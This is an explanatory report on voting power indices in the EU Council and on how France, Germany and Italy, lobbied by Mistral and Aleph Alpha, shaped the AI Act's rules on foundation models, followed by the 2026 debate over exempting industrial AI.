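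The last column comes from counting the joining orders in which the four-state condition changes the pivot. This happens only when the last three states to join have more than 35% of the population between them, which is true of 21 trios. Without the condition, the first member of the trio to join would be the pivot. With it, the other 24 states can pass the law by themselves, so the last of those 24 to join is the pivot. Each of the 2,925 possible trios is equally likely to come last, so the condition changes the pivot in 21 of every 2,925 orders, or 0.7%. Germany loses the most voting power because it belongs to 19 of the 21 trios.

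Petróczy and Csató leave the condition out because it disqualifies only 21 of the many millions of coalitions that could otherwise block. For the Shapley–Shubik index, that count is not quite enough to justify the omission, because the formula gives a coalition of 24 states far more weight than one of 14. Still, a shift of 0.2 points is small. France, Germany and Italy come last together in only one in 2,925 orders, so an average over all orders barely reflects the trio that opposed the AI Act's rules on foundation models, even though the condition denied them a veto.

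The paper's other main figure is the decisiveness index, which is the share of all possible coalitions that can pass a decision. For the Council it is 13.2%. The index is useful for comparing voting rules, but it does not predict the share of proposals the Council will pass, because the presidency looks for texts that enough governments will accept.

| Population required | States required | Coalitions with enough states | Coalitions that can pass a law |
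|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (present rule) | 15 | 35.1% | 13.2% |
| 60% | 17 | 12.4% | 8.4% |
| 61% | 14 | 50.0% | 20.8% |
| 57% | 13 | 64.9% | 30.1% |

The Franco-German working group's 60–60 proposal would make decisions considerably harder, even though it lowers one threshold and raises the other only slightly. Meeting the 60% threshold for states would require 17 of the 27, and only 12.4% of all coalitions have at least that many members. A 17-state rule would therefore be less decisive than the present rule even without a population test. The proposal would also strongly favour small states.

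Requiring 14 states with 61% of the population would make agreement easier and barely change the balance of power. Spain would lose the most, but its index would fall by only 2% of its present value. To block a law by population, states would then need more than 39% of the EU total, which the four that stopped the Platform Work Directive did not have. Petróczy and Csató do not claim that a higher decisiveness index is better, and they point out that a body that can decide in more ways may be less stable.

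Coleman calls the same quantity the power of a collectivity to act, and he applied it to the UN Security Council. He found the original Council nearly immobilised and the enlarged one even less able to act. The arithmetic can be reconstructed by counting an abstention as a no. With 11 members, a decision needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions (2.8%) could pass one. With 15 members and nine votes required, again including all five permanent members, 848 of 32,768 coalitions (2.6%) can.

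### What the indices leave out

The best-known critics of power indices are the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), they argue for rejecting the indices because these measures mishandle what governments want and cannot capture the procedure, above all who writes the proposal.

Their argument about preferences goes back to Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*. They imagine seven governments with one vote each, numbered from the one that wants the least European integration to the one that wants the most. A proposal needs five votes to pass. There are 21 possible coalitions of five, and a conventional index gives each government 1/7 of the power. But most of these coalitions make no sense. Governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 can hardly agree on something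 that 5, who stands between 4 and 6, would reject. Only three coalitions of five have no such gap: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. If only these count, the governments at the two ends have 1/15 of the power each, their neighbours 2/15 each and the three in the middle 3/15 each. Garrett and Tsebelis conclude that indices overestimate the power of governments with extreme views, such as the British at the time, and underestimate that of centrist ones, such as the Benelux countries.

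Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, reply that the test should also apply to the no side. If each government votes for whichever is closer to its own wishes, the proposal or the status quo, all the yes votes come from one end of the line and all the no votes from the other. This also rules out the coalition of 2 to 6, because its opponents, 1 and 7, are at opposite ends. Without that coalition, the middle three governments each still have a share of 2/10, and the other four have 1/10 each. The two governments at the ends therefore gain at the expense of their neighbours.

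*Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén, 2002) shows how preferences can leave a voter with no influence. When three voters with equal votes choose a point on a line by simple majority, the outcome is the point the middle voter prefers. A voter at either end can change its preferred point slightly without changing the outcome.

The contrast is sharper when votes are unequal. Suppose five states have to decide how many months a developer must test an AI model before release. State A has three votes, B, C, D and E have one each, and a proposal needs four of the seven votes to pass. A is the pivot whenever it joins a coalition second, third or fourth, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 60%, and the others have 10% each. A wants no testing, while B wants 6 months, C 7, D 8 and E 9. If any state can propose any number, they end up with 6. A proposal for 5 months would lose to 6 because B, C,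 D and E together have four votes, and a proposal for 7 would lose to 6 because A and B together have four. The result would still be 6 if A wanted 2 months, or 5. But if B wanted 5 months, the result would be 5, so B's preference determines the outcome even though its index is a sixth of A's.

A's 60% is still correct as an average. If the states' wishes were ordered at random, A would be in B's position three times out of five. Napel and Widgrén build their general method on this relation. They measure a member's influence in a particular situation, then average over all possible situations.

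The same committee also illustrates the objection about procedure. Suppose only E may make a proposal, and rejecting it leaves the committee with no testing rule. E proposes 9 months. B would have preferred 6 but accepts, because 9 is closer to 6 than 0, the result of having no rule. C and D also accept. If the threshold rises from four votes to five, A can block any rule by itself and gets exactly what it wants.

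| Votes required | Who can propose | Result | A's index | Every other state's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any state | 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 4 | Only E, without amendments | 9 months | 60% | 10% |
| 5 | Any state | No testing | 60% | 10% |

The threshold of five also limits Garrett and Tsebelis's claim about extreme governments. A's views are no more moderate than before, but they now match the default outcome, and A has a veto. An extreme government that is weak when the others can do without it becomes strong when they need its vote. Coleman's power to prevent reflects this change, rising from 7/8 to 1, but the Shapley–Shubik index stays the same.

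Garrett and Tsebelis also object that studies of the Council leave out the European Parliament. Felsenthal and Machover answer that several voting games can be combined into a larger one. If a parliament, treated as a single member, must also consent to the decisions of the committee of A, B and C, A's Shapley–Shubik index falls from 2/3 to 5/12, and the parliament's index is also 5/12. The combined game accounts for the Parliament's veto over AI laws but not for the influence of whoever drafts them, because it models only yes-or-no votes on a finished text. Napel and Widgrén defend power indices for other purposes but concede this point to the critics.

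### Is it a theory at all?

Max Albert argued in 2003 that the study of voting power is a branch of probability theory, that it predicts and explains nothing about the real world, and that political scientists can safely ignore it. He also rejected the principle behind the coin tosses, that possibilities are equally likely if nobody has a reason to think otherwise.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, offer a prediction to rebut him. They expected an enlarged Council to become deadlocked because the Treaty of Nice, which set the Council's voting rules before the present ones, drastically lowered the share of coalitions that could pass a law. This prediction could have turned out false, but it concerned the Council's general ability to decide. The theory gives no comparable prediction for a single law, and Felsenthal and Machover themselves say its main purpose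 is to help design voting rules, not to predict votes.

Albert questioned the coin-tossing assumption, asking why every division of the voters should be equally likely rather than every number of yes votes. With 20 voters, his alternative gives a unanimous yes the same chance as a ten–ten split, 1 in 21. Felsenthal and Machover call that irrational, because a ten–ten split can come about in 184,756 ways and a unanimous yes in only one. Yet Straffin's homogeneity model produces Albert's alternative, since every number of yes votes is equally likely if all voters share an unknown probability p of voting yes. This model leads to the Shapley–Shubik index, and Petróczy and Csató consider it more realistic than coin tossing. Albert was right that logic alone cannot settle the choice. For the Council, the evidence favours the homogeneity model. Under coin tossing, all 27 governments would vote yes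 once in 134 million votes, but they did so on the AI Act in February 2024.

Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, replies that some findings, such as Luxembourg's powerlessness in the early Council, need no assumption about probability. Another comes from the International Monetary Fund, where groups of countries share a seat on the executive board. In 2003 Spain, Mexico, Venezuela and five Central American countries formed one such group. If it decided by simple majority, any two of the three large members could reach the threshold, but no large member could reach it with only the small members' support. The three large members would therefore have had equal power, though Spain had the most votes, and the five small members would have had none.

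Leech also quotes the inventors of the indices, who said explicitly that the indices did not describe real behaviour. Another defender agreed with Albert that the theory makes no testable claims, but compared it to a method of measurement, which can be useful to theories that do make such claims.

Most of these replies rest on the distinction between a priori and a posteriori voting power. A posteriori power is what a member actually has, given its interests, allies and diplomatic skill. Felsenthal and Machover compare a priori power to equality before the law, which gives two people the same rights without making them equally successful. They argue that someone writing a voting rule should ignore current alliances because the rule will outlast the governments that formed them. Leech adds that if the rule reflected alliances, France might deserve fewer votes because it tends to side with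 Germany. However, someone who wants to know why the AI Act took the form it did has to consider alliances.

### Measures that include preferences

Several researchers have tried to build a posteriori measures. In 1999 Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed a strategic power index, based on the average distance between what a player wants and what the group decides. They compare this distance with that of a dummy, a player who wants things but has no vote:

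strategic power = (dummy's average distance − player's average distance) / dummy's average distance

The smaller a player's average distance, the higher its score. Felsenthal and Machover welcomed the idea and proved that if the possible outcomes are symmetrical and nobody's wishes are known, the new index equals the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant.

Napel and Widgrén object that the index measures success, not power. In one of their examples, three voters choose between −1, 0 and 1. Voter 1 always wants 0, which is also the status quo, and the other two want each of the three outcomes equally often. Voter 1's average distance from the result is 2/9, and that of the others is 4/9, so voter 1 appears to be the most powerful. But if voter 1 loses its vote and a tie leaves the status quo in place, all the results stay the same, so voter 1 was well placed but had no influence. Their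 real-world example is Luxembourg in the 1960s, which did well because it often shared the views of Belgium and the Netherlands, even though its vote didn't count.

It is similarly easy to misjudge a government's influence in AI negotiations. When the final text of a law resembles what a government asked for, the government may have won a concession, or it may have wanted what most others wanted anyway. Napel and Widgrén's alternative is to ask how the result would have changed if the government had wanted something else. For a real negotiation, that requires knowing all the participants' positions and how they bargained, which outsiders rarely do. The researcher must also choose which possible positions to average over. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, argue that the results depend on how the researcher divides up the possible states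 of the world.

*The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* reports that defenders of the older indices were very sceptical of preference-based measures. It responds that models borrowed from the physics of particles leave out people's strategic thinking about what others will do.

### Using an index for AI rules

For a single AI law, the most doubtful assumption is that all groups of states are equally likely to form. Governments with similar industries have a reason to vote together, and in 2023 France, Germany and Italy took a joint position on foundation models. But such groups may not last, and the three split over the Platform Work Directive a few months later. Felsenthal and Machover make the same point about Britain and Spain, which might be furthest apart on fishing but close on another issue.

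These differences seem to cancel out over many subjects. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) adjusted the Banzhaf index to real data in three ways and found that the averages of the adjusted versions moved towards the ordinary index. They infer that the Council has no stable winning coalitions. An a priori index may therefore be a fair guide to a state's influence over a decade of EU legislation but a poor guide to its influence over a single AI law.

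Voting power indices are also useful for designing a new body. If governments wanted to found an international AI agency with weighted votes, the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices would show whether any member had a vote that could never change the outcome, as happened to Luxembourg. Coleman's power to prevent would show how close each member came to having a veto, and the decisiveness index would show how much harder a higher threshold made it to reach agreement. None of these measures would show whether a country with large AI companies would join the agency.

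## How did France, Germany and Italy change the AI Act?

France, Germany and Italy wanted the AI Act to leave foundation models to codes of conduct. The Act instead puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on developers of the most capable models. But the adopted rules are lighter than the draft the three governments objected to, and they rely on codes that developers help to write.

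### The plan they objected to

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained nothing on foundation models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how they entered the text. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, added an article exempting general-purpose AI unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the law covered. France took over in 2022 and proposed duties for general-purpose AI that could end up in high-risk uses. Czechia then proposed applying all the high-risk duties to such AI. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on every foundation model, whatever its risk. France was chairing the Council when it first drafted duties of this kind, about a year and a half before France asked to keep them out of the law.

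Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and proposed stricter duties for more powerful models. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that Aleph Alpha co-signed, describes an early version with three tiers. Developers would have to document and test all foundation models. "Very capable" models, identified by the computing power used to train them, would also be tested by approved outsiders. A third tier covered general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users. Only two of the tiers concerned models, and the dispute in November was about a "two-tier approach".

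After a trilogue on 24 October, the Council and the Parliament seemed close to a deal. The Parliament had given up on uniform rules for all models, and Spain circulated a draft on 5 November. Under it, every developer would document what its model could and could not do and show that it respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also enter them in a public EU database, assess systemic risks and submit to audits. Kohn and van Neerven point out that these heavier duties would have fallen mainly on companies from outside Europe. Two days later Spain added a plan for enforcement. The Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain duties and could demand access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The two sides still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the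 Commission to do it within 18 months of the law taking effect, while the Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself.

Agreement within the Council then broke down on 9 November, when officials from several states used a meeting of its telecommunications working party to speak against any rules on foundation models. The most important of these states were Germany, France and Italy. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting the next day because Spain no longer had a clear mandate, Table.Media reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP that as he left the room he would have given the Act a 0% or 10% chance of passing. By the following Wednesday he put it at 50%.

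### What the three governments asked for

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a joint "non-paper", which is an informal document EU governments use to float a position without formally tabling it. The three governments support the Act as a whole and thank Spain for seeking a compromise. Their main argument is that the risk lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the technology. They accept rules for general-purpose AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots. For the underlying models, they oppose "un-tested norms" and propose "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They also reject "a two-tier approach for foundation models".

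The compulsory part would be a model card, a document describing the model that the developer makes available with it. The three governments suggest that it might include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use and known limits, and the results of bias studies and of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful or unintended output. Developers' own best practice would determine the content. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report any developer that broke the code.

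No sanctions would apply at first. After an observation period, the EU could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct breaches that others had reported. It would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of a sanction system, which would probably have required a new law.

Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, called the proposal "regulation-washing" and asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the three governments did allow for a supervisor and later sanctions. But a developer could have ignored the code for the whole observation period and faced only bad publicity. Bareis also objected that the plan would shift the costs of compliance and liability from a few large developers to the thousands of companies and public bodies that build on their models.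 That objection is harder to answer, since a small company can rarely inspect the model it builds on.

Two weeks after the non-paper, a Stanford University research centre on foundation models made a similar point, adding that model developers often have enough bargaining power to dictate the contracts (Stanford CRFM, 2023). It also found common ground in the dispute, since the Parliament, Spain and the three objectors all wanted developers to disclose information about their models. The centre judged most of the possible disclosures it listed to be cheap because developers already have the information, though summarising the training data and reporting on risks would cost somewhat more. These estimates were informal and excluded legal staff, and the centre did not estimate the cost of the heavier duties for the most capable models.

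### The December deal

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. All models would need model cards, those that posed a systemic risk would need extra monitoring, and codes of practice would be non-binding. Computing power would at first serve as the measure of systemic risk. The text did not mention sanctions, according to Kohn and van Neerven.

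The objection had more effect inside the Council. In early November the Spanish presidency had proposed audits. Three weeks later, on 27 November, it told the Parliament's negotiators that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Stanford CRFM noted that Spain itself still favoured two tiers, but it was negotiating for a divided Council.

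The Parliament insisted on binding rules. Its negotiators would accept a code of conduct if all developers also had basic legal duties, such as supplying technical information to the companies that used their models. For models with systemic risks, they wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact. In return, they suggested criteria that the EU could update as the technology changed, and an exemption for models used in basic research. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, reports that the Parliament was united and considered it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful AI and leave the whole burden on smaller companies.

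When the final trilogue began on 6 December, Eunews still described generative models as the real hurdle. The negotiators settled the rules on those models after 22 hours, Bertuzzi reports, but then got stuck on police use of AI. They reached a full agreement on 8 December.

The table compares the demands in the non-paper with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| What the three governments wanted | What the Act provides | Result |
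|---|---|---|
| No separate tier for the most capable models | A systemic-risk tier, which the Act presumes to cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations | Lost |
| Regulation of applications, not of the technology | A chapter of duties on the models themselves | Lost |
| Codes of conduct in place of legal rules | Binding duties, with codes of practice as a way to show compliance | Half won |
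| A model card as the only compulsory element | Technical documentation, plus a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Half won |
| No sanctions until after an observation period | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026, of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Half won |
| A governance body that writes guidelines and checks model cards | An AI Office in the Commission, which can also demand information and evaluate models | Half won |
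| A clear distinction between models and systems | Separate definitions and duties for each | Won |
| A role for European technical standards | Developers that follow harmonised standards benefit from a presumption that they comply | Won |

The codes of practice are the clearest compromise. The three governments had wanted a code to replace developers' duties, but under the Act a developer that does not follow one must show in some other way that it meets those duties. Developers and other interested parties draw up the codes for use until European standards exist, according to the German economy ministry (BMWK, 2024).

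Developers got a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not fine them for a breach. Those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. However, the law included fines from the start, and the three governments had wanted the EU to decide later whether to have any.

The systemic-risk tier was a defeat in principle for the European companies, but it had little effect on them at the time. In March 2024 GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels. The Act also exempts developers of open-source models from most documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. That suited Mistral, which has released many of its models for anyone to download. Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories had proposed a similar exemption in October, under which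 developers who published a model and its documentation would have no further duties.

How much the three governments changed the Act depends on which earlier text the final deal is compared with. Corporate Europe Observatory uses the Parliament's position of June 2023 and concludes that most of the binding duties disappeared. The Spanish draft of 5 November is a better baseline, because the Parliament had already accepted tiers in October, before the three objected. Compared with that draft, the main losses are the compulsory audits and the entry in a public database, and the main gain for developers is the larger role of the codes. BMWK attributes the limited obligations partly to the German government's advocacy. No other participant has confirmed this in detail, and some of the softening may have come from the Commission's own wish for a deal.

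### The search for a fourth state

The December deal still needed the ambassadors' approval, and the three governments were unenthusiastic about it. Bertuzzi reports that they tried to influence the preamble while officials were finishing the text, but the negotiators had already settled the articles. Belgium, which took over the presidency in January, presented the final version on 24 January and told governments they could accept or reject it but not change it. France tried to delay the vote. Mangin reports in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* that France and Germany also wanted to revisit the rules on general-purpose systems, and that some governments wanted a smaller role for the AI Office.

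France was looking for enough opponents to win concessions or defeat the deal. Since three states cannot block a law however large they are, it needed Germany, Italy and at least one more. Austria was the obvious candidate, and PYMNTS wrote that four dissenting countries could derail the law. But Austria had different complaints, about data protection, the exceptions for police and remote biometric identification, which suggests that it wanted a stricter law. Members of a blocking coalition can want different alternatives as long as they refuse the same text. Each must still prefer no deal to the one on offer, though, and Austria would have lost all of the Act's limits on biometric surveillance if the law had failed.

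Slovakia also had reservations, but they had little to do with Mistral. It asked for clearer definitions, international alignment and the freedom to regulate AI that people use outside their work. Most other governments had also reserved their position on 24 January, mainly because they had not had time to study the text. Any fourth state would have been enough to block the Act, but none of these accounts names one that was prepared to vote against it because of its rules on models.

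The plan also depended on Germany, where the opposition had narrowed to one minister, Volker Wissing. He was the digital minister and belonged to the liberal FDP, one of the three parties in the governing coalition. The economy and justice ministries shared the lead on the AI Act, but Wissing could still have kept the coalition from agreeing on a position. Germany would then have abstained, which counts as a vote against.

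He was also losing support outside the government. On 26 January KI Bundesverband (2024), the German AI industry association, criticised parts of the Act, especially its definition of AI. But it asked whether the law's failure would do more damage, since the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave conventional companies uncertain for months about how to use AI in their products.

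Four days later Wissing dropped his opposition. He called the outcome an acceptable compromise and said he had obtained improvements for small and medium-sized companies, according to Agence Europe. His spokesman said Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices, IAPP reported. The adopted Act applies to many such devices, so Germany did not get that exemption in 2024.

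Without Germany, even France, Italy, Austria and Slovakia together did not have the population needed to block the Act. The French government was also divided. Its economy ministry disliked the deal, but the culture ministry wanted to protect authors and other rights holders, and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for police. On the morning of 2 February, France was the last state holding out, according to sources in Insurance Journal, and it then agreed to support the text subject to "strict conditions". The ambassadors approved the Act unanimously that afternoon. JURIST's *EU officially approves world’s first landmark AI legislation* (2024) reports that ministers did the same in May.

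France obtained concessions for its vote. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* lists regular updating of the threshold for systemic risk and a recital on trade secrets, which the Commission must take into account in later legislation. A recital is part of a law's preamble that guides how courts and officials read the law but creates no duties itself. France's economy ministry said, "The French position has become favourable because we have been heard".

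These were small concessions. In November, the Parliament had already suggested criteria that could change over time, and a source told Agence Europe that the definition of models with systemic risk was still the same. Updating the threshold could help Mistral if the Commission raised it as models grew, but the Commission can also lower it. The recital probably matters more, because it affects how much developers must reveal about their training data. Under it, the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, which protects developers and gives rights holders less information.

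### Lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

News outlets that were not campaigning on the issue reported that both companies lobbied their governments. One of these reports, published by Insurance Journal on 2 February, cites sources for the claim. Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), an extract from the official German lobby register, shows that Aleph Alpha first registered on 17 August 2023. These sources establish that the lobbying took place but not what it achieved.

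Most of the details come from campaign groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's account draws on research by two other watchdogs, LobbyControl in Germany and the Observatoire des Multinationales in France. According to this account, Aleph Alpha met German ministers or state secretaries 12 times from June to November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and Wissing. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat in August. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications and not models, which is the central argument of the non-paper.

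Mistral had only 22 employees, but one of its co-founders was Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. He was also a shareholder and advised the company on public affairs. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Mistral and Dust, another French AI company, were invited to dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had made a suggestion one week and the highest level of the state had announced something based on it the next. According to the group, O had called for more regulation of AI as a minister in 2022, even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States.

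O told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that his views had not moved "d'un iota" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He supports strict rules for risky uses, including AI for children, which his new company sells. He also accepts duties that depend on the number of users. He opposes regulation based on the computing power used in training because, he argues, a powerful model may be used for something as harmless as studying clouds for the weather service. That position is compatible with his 2022 statement. But some of his testimony is inaccurate. He said that the disputed rules entered the negotiations in September 2023, although the Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models in June. He also said that developers above the computing threshold must ask for authorisation, whereas the Act requires them to notify the Commission.

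The companies were satisfied with the result. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, as telling *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis said that a lot of work had brought "significant improvements on the finish line". Neither remark proves that the companies caused the changes, but Andrulis's suggests that lobbying, by them or by others, had helped.

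Aleph Alpha's public position was milder than the German government's. The October statement, which the company co-signed, rejected computing power as a test of risk but did not oppose tiers. It proposed distinguishing open models from closed ones, which would face compulsory outside testing and independent audits. The German government then signed a paper that rejected tiers altogether. Either the company asked for more in private, as LobbyControl's documents suggest, or the governments went further than it needed.

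American companies wanted something similar. Google also warned against a framework with several tiers in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). If the three governments had succeeded, OpenAI and Google would have benefited most, since the upper tier was aimed at models like theirs. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Mistral did the "dirty work" for the large American companies, whose own lobbying reportedly eased towards the end. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* confirms that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front. The overlap justifies the question, but Mistral had enough reasons of its own to oppose the rules.

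The strongest claim for the companies' influence comes from *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. Wang observes that EU lawmakers resisted heavy lobbying by large American companies until June 2023 and made major concessions only after Mistral and Aleph Alpha became involved. Wang attributes this to the two European companies' access to their own governments, their credibility and their closeness to European values. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the trilogues began in the same months and lawmakers usually make their concessions in trilogues, so timing alone cannot show which explanation is right.

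### Why objecting worked better in November than in January

A good explanation has to cover both why the three governments changed the Council's position substantially in November and why France gained little in January, even though the same group backed it at first.

The concessions shrank as the threat to block weakened. In November, the presidency could have gone ahead without France, Germany and Italy only if all 24 other governments had supported it, which was not guaranteed. By 2 February, Germany had left the group and France could no longer assemble a blocking minority, so Belgium did not need to offer France more than a recital.

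Spain may also have been reluctant to outvote the EU's three largest members, whether or not they could find a fourth country to form a blocking minority. It responded to the walk-out by negotiating directly with the governments concerned, which fits either explanation. The events of January count somewhat against the idea that Spain was reluctant, because Belgium was willing to make France choose between giving in and being outvoted. The comparison is imperfect, though, because in November the Council could change its position by itself, whereas in January any change to the articles would have meant reopening the deal with the Parliament.

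The elections of June 2024 first helped the objectors and then the law's supporters. Kohn and van Neerven estimated that negotiators had until about February to reach an agreement in time. Before the December deal, this deadline put pressure on Spain and the Parliament, which wanted the law most, to win over the objectors quickly. After the deal, the deadline worked against France. There was no time to negotiate another text, so a vote against this one risked leaving the EU without an AI Act for a long time, and France, Germany and Italy had said in their non-paper that they wanted one.

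German coalition politics better explain when Germany dropped its opposition than why it objected in the first place. Habeck, a Green, had also called for "innovation-friendly" rules on general-purpose AI after meeting French and Italian officials in October, so the objection did not come only from the FDP. By late January, Wissing was alone in his opposition. If he had held out for three more days, Germany might have abstained, as it did on the Platform Work Directive two weeks later.

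The governments may have meant what they said, and sincere doubts may have made their position easier to defend, but the repeated references to European companies in the non-paper and in almost every report of the talks suggest that industrial policy mattered more. There were reasons for doubt. Computing power is a crude measure of risk, as Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories argued, because it does not measure what a model can do or how people use it, and developers can design around a fixed number. The AI Act had also begun as a law about uses, and rules for models did not fit easily into it. But these doubts would have justified a better criterion for the upper tier, or a review clause, and the three governments rejected the tier itself. They also offered no evidence in the non-paper that codes would work.

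### Why Italy joined

Bertuzzi describes Italy as the least exposed of the three because it had no company like Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Italy was also less prominent at first. IAPP's report on the walk-out mentions only France and Germany, and Kohn and van Neerven describe Italy as supporting the other two.

Italy's economic interests arguably conflicted with the common position it signed. A country whose companies mostly use other people's models would gain from rules that force developers to document them. Stanford CRFM noted that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted such rules. Italy most likely signed because it valued cooperation with France and Germany on industrial policy. Officials from the three countries had met with industry representatives in October to discuss joint work on AI, and the common position followed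 within weeks. None of the available accounts gives the Italian government's reasons for signing.

Italy also gave up the position easily. It held the G7 presidency in 2024 and had made AI one of its themes, so it did not want to be seen wrecking the first general AI law. After the vote, the government's undersecretary for innovation, Alessio Butti, praised Italy's "decisive contribution" to the agreement. According to *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (Briganti, 2024), he said Italy had wanted all AI applications, including the most advanced generative models, to operate under simple and rigorous rules. In November, however, Italy had asked for codes of conduct to govern those models.

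### What became of the two companies

Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models in September 2024, seven months after the ambassadors' vote. In summer 2025 it told the Commission that it would sign only the transparency and copyright chapters of the code of practice, because it no longer developed models covered by the systemic risk chapter, according to *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) described Mistral as the only European start-up left by January 2025 that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google.

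Mistral grew quickly. Mensch told the French inquiry in May 2026 that it had 1,000 employees, planned to spend €1 billion on research and development that year, and aimed for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. The company has signed the code of practice. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mensch says that five people work on compliance with all the digital rules, not just the AI Act. He finds this tiresome but affordable for a company of Mistral's size, and argues that it would deter someone starting a company. Asked what made European regulation so heavy, he mainly blamed the differences between member states' company, labour and tax laws. O told the same inquiry that Europe's first problem was money.

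It remains unclear whether strict rules would have crippled European developers. Aleph Alpha stopped competing almost a year before any duties on models applied, so compliance cannot have been the cause, although the company may have anticipated the cost. Mistral's growth suggests that the adopted Act was bearable, but nobody can say how it would have done under the Spanish draft, which included audits. O asked whether Mistral could have been founded after the Act. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that new AI companies were still starting in France every day.

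Mistral later became less content with the law than Mensch had sounded in early 2024. It joined Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*.

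## What happened when Germany sought looser rules for industrial AI in 2026?

At the Hannover Messe, a large industrial fair, in April 2026, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to free industrial AI from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation", according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Almost all the governments in the Council opposed the change he supported, so Germany did not have the votes there. Yet the AI omnibus, which the EU adopted in June, took machinery out of the high-risk rules that the AI Act applies directly to manufacturers. The European Parliament, where Merz's party belongs to the largest group, had demanded this.

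### Two lists of product laws

The AI Act treats AI in products in two ways, depending on which section of its Annex I lists the product's safety law. Section A includes the laws on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, and manufacturers of these products must meet the AI Act's high-risk duties directly. Section B includes the law on civil aviation, and manufacturers of products under this section face those duties only once the EU has written them into the product's safety law.

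The Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B. Hahn and Voss (2026), two German members of the Parliament who negotiated for their political groups, defended the move in *Simplifying AI without reducing protection*. They argued that multiple layers of regulation weaken Europe in international competition. Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that Siemens said the reform had to deliver on "stopping double regulation". The industry lobby DigitalEurope estimated the unnecessary compliance costs at up to €31 billion.

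*Simplification Without Deregulation*, a joint non-paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, argues against the change. The three governments say that several duties would lapse under Section B, including quality management, registration in the EU database and reporting of serious incidents. They compare the AI Act with the Machinery Regulation, the product law that supporters of the change cited most often. The AI Act requires manufacturers to control the quality of their training data, which the Machinery Regulation does not mention. It also requires a system for monitoring products after sale, while the Machinery Regulation requires a register of complaints.

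Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, illustrate the stakes with a forklift truck that uses AI to detect people and brake in an emergency. The truck fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. Nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because the system kept no record.

The three governments also made the practical objection that giving each product law its own AI rules would multiply delays. The EU was postponing the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. Those standards cover all sectors, so with separate rules the standards bodies would have to start again sector by sector.

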